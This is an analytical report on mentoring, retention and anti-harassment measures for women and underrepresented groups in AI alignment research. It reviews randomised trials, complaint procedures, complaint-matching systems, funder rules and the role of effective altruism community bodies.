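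Blind review of applications could help alignment programmes find good candidates at little-known universities and in countries that send few people into the field. A programme might first judge an anonymous research proposal or work test, then read references only for applicants who pass. But if references decide who gets the final places, people with contacts in the field would keep much of their advantage.

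### What alignment and EA groups have tried

Magnify Mentoring, which grew out of effective altruism, matches women and people from other underrepresented groups with more experienced mentors. Athena, the programme Short organised, offers research mentoring to women who want to work on alignment. Neither appears to have published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part.

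It is hard to judge a mentoring programme from its participants' later careers without a comparison. Suppose that 14 of 20 participants have AI safety jobs a year later. Because the programme chose promising and motivated people, 14 of them might have found such jobs anyway. Good ratings show that participants liked the programme, which is a reason to continue it, but not that it kept anyone in the field.

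Trends can mislead in the same way. Women's share of MATS applicants rose sharply between 2023 and 2026, while the field grew quickly and AI risk became much better known. Any programme for women that ran during those years could be credited with some of the rise, but there is no way to tell how much it contributed.

A programme with more applicants than places can get better evidence with little effort. It could list everyone it considers good enough, draw lots for the last places, and a few years later look up both those who won the draw and those who lost.

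### Why small programmes cannot tell whether they work

A programme with 20 participants would learn very little even from a perfect lottery. Suppose that 80% of women normally stay in alignment research for three years, and that mentoring raises this to 90%. That would be an excellent result, because it would halve the number who leave. The number of people needed in each group to detect it is:

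n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who stay without mentoring and p₂ the share who stay with it. The 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 80% stay without mentoring and 90% stay with it, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 people in each group. The trial needs about 400 people in total, slightly more than CeMENT had.

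| Retention with mentoring, if 80% stay without it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 82% | About 6,000 |
| 85% | About 900 |
| 90% | About 200 |
| 95% | About 70 |

With 20 people in each group, a trial would miss an improvement in retention from 80% to 90% at least six times out of seven. Even if all 20 mentored women stayed and only 16 of the 20 others did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

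Small trials that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. The engineering trial had 50 people in each group, so a gap had to be about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the true gain were 10 points, the trial would either be inconclusive or overestimate the gain. The results for female peer mentors may therefore overstate their benefit.

### A trial that fellowships could run together

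MATS has about 360 fellows a year. If 30% are women, it would need almost four years to enrol 400 women. At the same share, all research fellowships together would graduate perhaps 600 to 750 women in 2026. Programmes that train half of them could enrol 400 in little more than a year.

One option is to test a workshop modelled on CeMENT for women who have just finished a fellowship. Groups of four or five women working on similar topics would meet a senior researcher for two days, then by video call every few months. The senior researcher should come from outside the organisations where the participants work or hope to work, so that a participant can ask for advice about a hostile manager without risking her job.

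An independent coordinator would draw lots within each fellowship and research area to keep the two groups similar. This would be fair as long as more women wanted a place than the mentors could take. Women who lost the draw would keep all the usual support from their fellowship.

Some of them would probably find a place later, as 17% did in the CeMENT trial. If the same happened here, the measured effect would shrink, and the trial would need nearly 290 women in each group instead of 200. The workshop could admit men too, since men from little-known universities may also lack contacts. But if it raised retention from 80% to 90% among women and had no effect among men, detecting that difference between women and men would take about 1,800 people, half of them women.

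The main outcome should be whether each woman still works on AI safety after three years. The coordinator could check this mostly from public profiles. Ginther and colleagues, who searched largely online, found all but seven of their 365 economists. A one-year result would be less reliable. In the engineering trial, every student with a female mentor was still in engineering after a year, but about a fifth later graduated in something else.

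The coordinator should also ask everyone how colleagues treat them, and ask those who leave why they left. Mentoring might keep women in the field by helping them leave hostile teams or put up with bad treatment, and the retention rate would look the same either way. The fellowships should agree in advance to publish the results, because a programme that depends on donors has little reason to publicise a failure.

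A second lottery could test whether fellowships bring people into the field. MATS could take the 40 applicants closest to its cut-off in each cohort and draw lots for 20 places. This would lower the cohort's quality only slightly, since MATS found that ranking the best applicants was largely guesswork. If 70% of the winners and 50% of the losers later worked on AI safety, five cohorts (less than two years of fellowships) would provide enough people to detect the difference. Some of the losers would join other fellowships, so the result would show how much MATS helps compared with the applicants' alternatives, not compared with no fellowship.

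## Which measures reduce harassment and exclusion?

Group training for male students reduced harassment in a randomised trial at colleges in Delhi. In American firms, women's share of management tended to rise after firms trained managers to spot and stop harassment, but not after they set up formal complaint procedures. Short online courses change people's stated attitudes more than their behaviour. It is easy to count who has adopted codes of conduct, funders' rules and award schemes, but hard to tell whether they work. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures in alignment research.

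### Harassment programmes in American firms

Training teaches people to recognise harassment, so complaints can rise even while conduct improves. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) therefore measures programmes indirectly, by women's share of managers. Women often quit after being harassed, so a programme that works should leave a firm with more women managers. The study covered 805 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, the period when most of these programmes began.

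| Programme | What it involves | Women's share of management afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Manager training | Spotting harassment, stepping in, handling complaints | Rose for white, Black and Asian-American women |
| Employee training | Forbidden behaviour and its punishments | Fell for white women |
| Grievance procedure | A formal way to file a complaint | Fell for Asian-American women, no clear change for others |

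The results also depended on how many managers were already women. Where women held less than 7% of management jobs, white women's share rose by about 16% after manager training, for example from 4% of managers to 4.6%. In these workplaces, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women fell after the firm introduced a grievance procedure. Manager training helped these three groups only where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs.

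Dobbin and Kalev think manager training works better because it treats managers as allies of the victim, while employee training treats employees as suspects. In some experiments, men who were already inclined to harass became more so after training on forbidden behaviour. Grievance procedures can expose women to revenge. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who complained faced retaliation.

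The timing of these programmes could distort estimates of their effects. A firm might set up a grievance procedure because harassment was getting worse, or train its managers because a new chief executive also wanted to promote women. Dobbin and Kalev adjusted for many other policies and found that general diversity training for managers had no similar effect, which makes the second possibility less likely. But firms did not adopt these programmes at random, and the data are more than 20 years old.

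Women make up 8% of MATS mentors. At workplaces where they made up a similar share of managers, manager training was followed by gains for white women but not for other women. Most of these workplaces had more than 100 employees, whereas an alignment nonprofit with five staff may have no manager to train except its founder.

Bystander training teaches everyone to step in, much as manager training teaches managers to. Dobbin and Kalev recommend bystander training, but their data did not include it. In studies of students and soldiers, people who took it were more willing to intervene or more often said they had done so, but those results do not show that harassment fell.

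### Randomised trials of training

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) tested an hour-long voluntary diversity course at a global company. Of the 10,983 employees invited, 3,016 began a course, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a similar course on listening skills instead. At the end, employees who had taken the diversity course expressed more support for women and were more willing to admit their own biases than those who had taken the listening course.

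Over the next few months, the company ran three programmes that seemed unrelated to the diversity course. Employees could invite colleagues to a mentoring coffee, nominate someone for recognition or offer to phone a new recruit. On average, the course did not change how employees treated women in any of the three. American women invited more women to coffee, with about one extra invitation for every five women who took the course, but largely because they wanted advice from senior colleagues. American employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for recognition, but white American employees did not. The course therefore mostly changed the behaviour of the people it was meant to help, rather than those who might have mistreated them.

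The Delhi trial in *Tackling Sexual Harassment* (Sharma, 2023) measured harassment itself. Men in randomly chosen college classes took three to five hours of training together. They learned what harassment is, which laws apply and how to help a victim, and they discussed anonymous accounts from women at their colleges. Three to four months later, women in those classes reported slightly less harassment by classmates. Reports of groping and other extreme acts by classmates fell from 1% to zero.

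The men's own attitudes did not measurably change, but they became more likely to think their classmates disapproved of harassment. That suggests some men held back because they feared for their reputation. Training only women, at another college, had no detectable effect. After two to three years, the effect on overall harassment was no longer statistically significant. But in the abstract of another version of the paper, Sharma reports a significant reduction for up to three years, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted.

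A much cheaper approach may also work. Folke, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Attitudes to Combat Sexual Harassment*, added two facts to a survey that some Norwegian military recruits took on arrival: many earlier recruits thought sexual jokes could count as harassment, and women did as well as men on military tests. The trial covered 949 recruits, who then shared rooms for eight weeks.

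Recruits who had read the two facts were less tolerant of harassment, and about half of that effect remained at the end of the eight weeks. Women who shared rooms with them reported about a third less harassment by roommates, but chance could easily explain the difference. The facts may also have made women more likely to notice and remember harassment, which would hide part of any improvement.

A residential fellowship could copy both ideas by holding one in-person session for the whole group, so that everyone hears what the others consider unacceptable, and surveying fellows at the end. The Delhi result gives some reason for hope because fellows, like the students, see the same people every day, but fellows are older and come from many countries.

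### What happens after a complaint

Complaint procedures have a poor record in Dobbin and Kalev's data, but an organisation still needs some way to learn about misconduct and decide what to do. A fair procedure protects both the person who complains and the person accused:

| Step | Who should act | Protection for the complainant | Protection for the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A trained contact, with an alternative outside the organisation | Can get advice before deciding whether to go ahead | Few people learn of the complaint |
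| Temporary measures | A senior manager with no stake in the case | Does not have to work with the accused | Keeps pay and is not presumed guilty |
| Investigation | Somebody independent of both people | Retaliation is itself an offence | Sees the allegations and can answer them |
| Decision | Somebody other than the investigator | Learns the outcome | Knows the standard of proof and can appeal |
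| Follow-up | The original contact | Regular checks for retaliation, including poor references | Penalty goes no further than the decision |

*CEA's response to sexual harassment* is a former employee's account of lacking one of these protections. Her employer expected her to keep sharing an office with the colleague who had harassed her. She later reached a settlement with CEA.

Good rules help only if people use them. The Department of Defense's *FY25 Annual Report* on sexual assault in the US military found that about a third of victims reported the assault. The most common reasons for not reporting were thinking nothing would be done, thinking the incident was not serious enough and fearing a backlash from colleagues. Of the women who experienced unwanted sexual contact, 39% said the same person had sexually harassed them beforehand, but only 6% of those had complained about the harassment.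 If more people had reported the harassment and commanders had acted, the military might have prevented some of the assaults.

The military also limits punishment for minor offences, such as underage drinking, that come to light when a victim reports an assault. A fellowship could adopt a similar policy. Otherwise, a fellow who broke a house rule on drugs at a party might not report an assault that happened there.

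### Systems that wait for a second report

Many victims do not want to be the first to accuse someone. Ayres and Unkovic, in *Information Escrows*, proposed a system in which a victim gives a complaint to a trusted third party, who holds it until someone else names the same person. The US military has run a version called CATCH since 2019:

1. A victim anonymously enters what they know about the suspect.
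2. Investigators at a central office, away from the victim's base, compare it with other entries and open investigations.
3. If they find a match, support staff tell the victim.
4. The victim decides whether to make a formal report.

Entries in the Department of Defense's CATCH system stay active for ten years, according to *CATCH Program Procedures*. By September 2025 the system had received 3,571 submissions and produced 203 matches, or about one for every 18 submissions. Callisto, a nonprofit that runs a similar system for people with .edu email addresses, says 15% of entries in a two-year pilot led to a match. These figures do not show how many offenders were stopped.

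The chance of a match depends heavily on how many victims use the system. If each victim decides independently, the chance that at least two of an offender's victims make an entry is:

| Victims of the same person | 10% of victims use it | 30% use it | 50% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 47% | 81% |

Alignment research would therefore need one complaint-matching system for the whole field. If every organisation had its own, complaints about a researcher who harassed one person at a fellowship and another at a company would never match. Even a shared system would miss anyone with a single victim, and an offender could hurt more people while the first complaint waited for a match, so victims should be able to release their complaints at any time.

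A second complaint also makes the first more credible. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2018) models true and false accusers who stand to gain and lose the same amount. Offenders tend to repeat their behaviour, so a real victim has more reason than a liar to expect that someone else will come forward. But two friends could invent matching stories, which is a particular concern in a field where many people know each other. A match should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

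A different technique measures how common harassment is without revealing who reported it. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes phone surveys of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The surveys automatically recorded some answers as complaints at random, so a manager who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had really made it. Reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8% to about 6.7%, and reports of physical harassment from 1.5% to about 5.9%.

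Researchers can subtract the false complaints because they know how many the survey adds. Suppose the survey turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes", and 28% of the recorded answers are "yes":

true rate = (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 10%

With 600 replies, the margin of error would be about 4 or 5 percentage points. The method could give a useful figure for the whole field or for a large company's safety staff, but not for a team of five.

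### Rules set by funders and conferences

Since 2018, the US National Science Foundation has required universities to report any finding that the leader of a funded project has harassed someone. The foundation can then ask for a new leader or end the grant. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, also followed up on harassment concerns, and universities replaced 14 project leaders.

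Such rules affect some offenders, but nobody seems to have measured whether they reduce harassment. They could also discourage formal findings. A university that fears losing a grant may let a professor resign quietly before its investigation ends, and the next employer may never hear of the case.

Funders could have more influence in alignment research than in most of science, because Coefficient Giving could reach most nonprofits in the field by changing its grant terms. A mistaken decision by such a dominant funder would also seriously harm the accused, so the funder should leave the investigation to someone independent and allow an appeal.

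Codes of conduct are common at conferences, but a code may do little if attendees never read it. The best evidence on posted rules comes from a 2016 experiment on Reddit's science forum, in which J. Nathan Matias displayed the forum's rules at the top of a random subset of 2,190 discussions. In discussions that displayed the rules, newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and about 70% more newcomers took part. LessWrong and the EA Forum could easily repeat this trial. The trial is weaker evidence about conduct at a conference dinner, where no moderator can delete a remark.

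Athena SWAN, a British scheme founded in 2005, gives universities and departments awards for reviewing gender equality and planning improvements. Many more medical schools applied after 2011, when a government research funder said it would expect schools competing for certain large grants to hold a silver award. The funder dropped this condition in 2020. The economist Ian Gregory-Smith found that women's careers in medical schools had improved since 2011, but could not attribute the improvement to the awards.

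Departments that win awards may have treated women well before they applied, so comparing them with other departments can make the scheme look more effective than it is. The awards also take a lot of paperwork, and critics complain that women do much of it. A similar award for alignment organisations would be more informative if it depended on results, such as exit rates and anonymous survey answers, though most of these organisations are too small to produce reliable figures.

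### Who handles complaints around alignment research

Staff at large AI companies have the most formal protection. They can complain to a manager or HR, and in the United States they can go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), usually within 180 or 300 days of the incident. A 2022 US law stops employers from enforcing secrecy or non-disparagement promises about sexual harassment if staff signed them before the dispute began. OpenAI therefore could not enforce the exit agreements that discouraged criticism of the company in such cases.

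The main federal law on workplace discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 staff, so many alignment organisations are too small for it to apply. State law can still cover them. California's ban on harassment applies to employers of any size and also protects contractors, interns and volunteers. An organisation in Berkeley therefore has legal duties towards a visiting researcher that a similar one in another state might not have.

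Outside employers, the main body dealing with harassment is the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The team can talk to someone who has caused harm, keep them out of CEA's events and warn other groups, according to CEA's *What does “community health” mean?*. It cannot order anyone to give evidence, and it has no authority over a private party. Wise (2022), in *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community*, describes the team's aim as reducing harm while treating the accused fairly.

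In a reply to readers of their post, Low and colleagues wrote that the team does not want anyone at CEA events if there is good reason to think they committed a serious offence, such as assault, however valuable their work. The team had made about five exceptions in seven years, for example when the victim feared that a ban would put them in more danger.

The team may consider the value of someone's work when the conduct was minor or the team has only rumours. If organisers or grantmakers want to accept the person, the team may talk to the person about their behaviour or suggest that somebody else do part of the project. Several readers objected that victims would be less likely to report a prominent researcher if they thought the value of the researcher's work might affect the decision. The policy limits that risk by not allowing the value of the work to count when the offence is serious,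 but a victim may not know whether the team will consider an offence serious or find enough evidence.

The team generally does not try to block research funding when its only concern is how someone behaves in person. That makes sense for a researcher who works alone, but less so if the grant also pays for an assistant or lets the researcher mentor students.

Independent researchers fall into the largest gap, because who can help them depends on where the incident happened:

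| Setting | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Programme staff | Separate the people involved or remove one |
| Conference | The organiser | Ban someone from future events |
| Shared office | Whoever runs it | End someone's access |
| Private party or shared house | Police, or the host | Investigate a crime, or stop inviting someone |
| Project between two grant holders | The funder | Change or refuse a grant |

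Someone who harasses people in several informal settings may receive only a mild warning in each, because nobody sees the whole pattern. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* points out that it is often unclear whose job it is to find out the truth in such settings. It also concludes that most people lack the skills to investigate these cases well, especially as unpaid volunteers. Funders could pay for an independent service that anyone working on AI safety could contact, whether or not they had an employer.

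### Unfair findings, lost collaboration and cost

A false accusation can do great harm in a field where a few people's opinions decide who gets hired. In the military, investigators classed 1% of cases as false or baseless, according to the Department of Defense's *FY24 Annual Report*. The true rate of false reports is unknown. In about a third of cases, disciplinary action was impossible, for example because there was too little evidence or the victim did not want to take part, and those reports could have been true or false.

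The risk of an unfair finding depends on how many complaints are false and how accurately investigators judge them. Suppose investigators uphold 70% of true complaints and 10% of false ones. If 5 in 100 complaints are false, fewer than 1 in 100 upheld complaints would be false. If 20 in 100 are false, the figure would be about 3 in 100. A careless investigator who upheld half of those 20 false complaints could raise it to about 15 in 100.

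Rules against harassment could also make men avoid working with women. Marina Gertsberg found that junior women in economics started fewer research projects after the #MeToo movement began in 2017, mostly because they worked less often with new male coauthors at their own university. The decline was concentrated at universities with vague harassment policies and many public cases. Other changes at those universities might explain part of the decline, but the result supports rules that say exactly what is forbidden, because a man who knows he may invite a colleague to discuss a paper has less reason to avoid her.

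The Delhi trial also found that the share of students in a romantic relationship with a classmate fell by 1.3 percentage points, from 2.3%, and that women became more likely to choose other women as partners in an experimental game. Sharma thinks women grew more cautious because they could no longer tell which men behaved well only to avoid disapproval. A decline in romances between colleagues might be fine for a fellowship, but it would be a problem if men and women also formed fewer research partnerships.

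Cost matters most to small organisations. If an outside investigation costs $30,000, a nonprofit that spends $300,000 a year would need a tenth of its budget for one case, which gives it a strong reason not to investigate thoroughly. If 70 organisations shared the cost of three investigations a year, each would pay about $1,300 a year. A major funder could easily pay the whole $90,000.

### Cuts to diversity programmes in the United States

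In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes and to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run none that break anti-discrimination law. Harassment remains illegal, so employers can still train managers, investigate complaints and punish offenders. But in January 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its detailed guidance on harassment, which leaves small organisations with less free advice on how to follow the law.

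The government has spared some work on sexual misconduct from cuts. In September 2025, the military exempted sexual assault support staff from a hiring freeze and authorised extra posts for them.

Programmes that admit only women or minorities face the greatest legal risk. A women's mentoring scheme at a university with federal grants might have to admit men, while a privately funded one abroad would be much less affected. Most alignment nonprofits depend on private donors, so the direct effect on them is probably small. The indirect effect may be larger. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 grants in 2025, many of them related to diversity, and some of that research could have shown which measures work.
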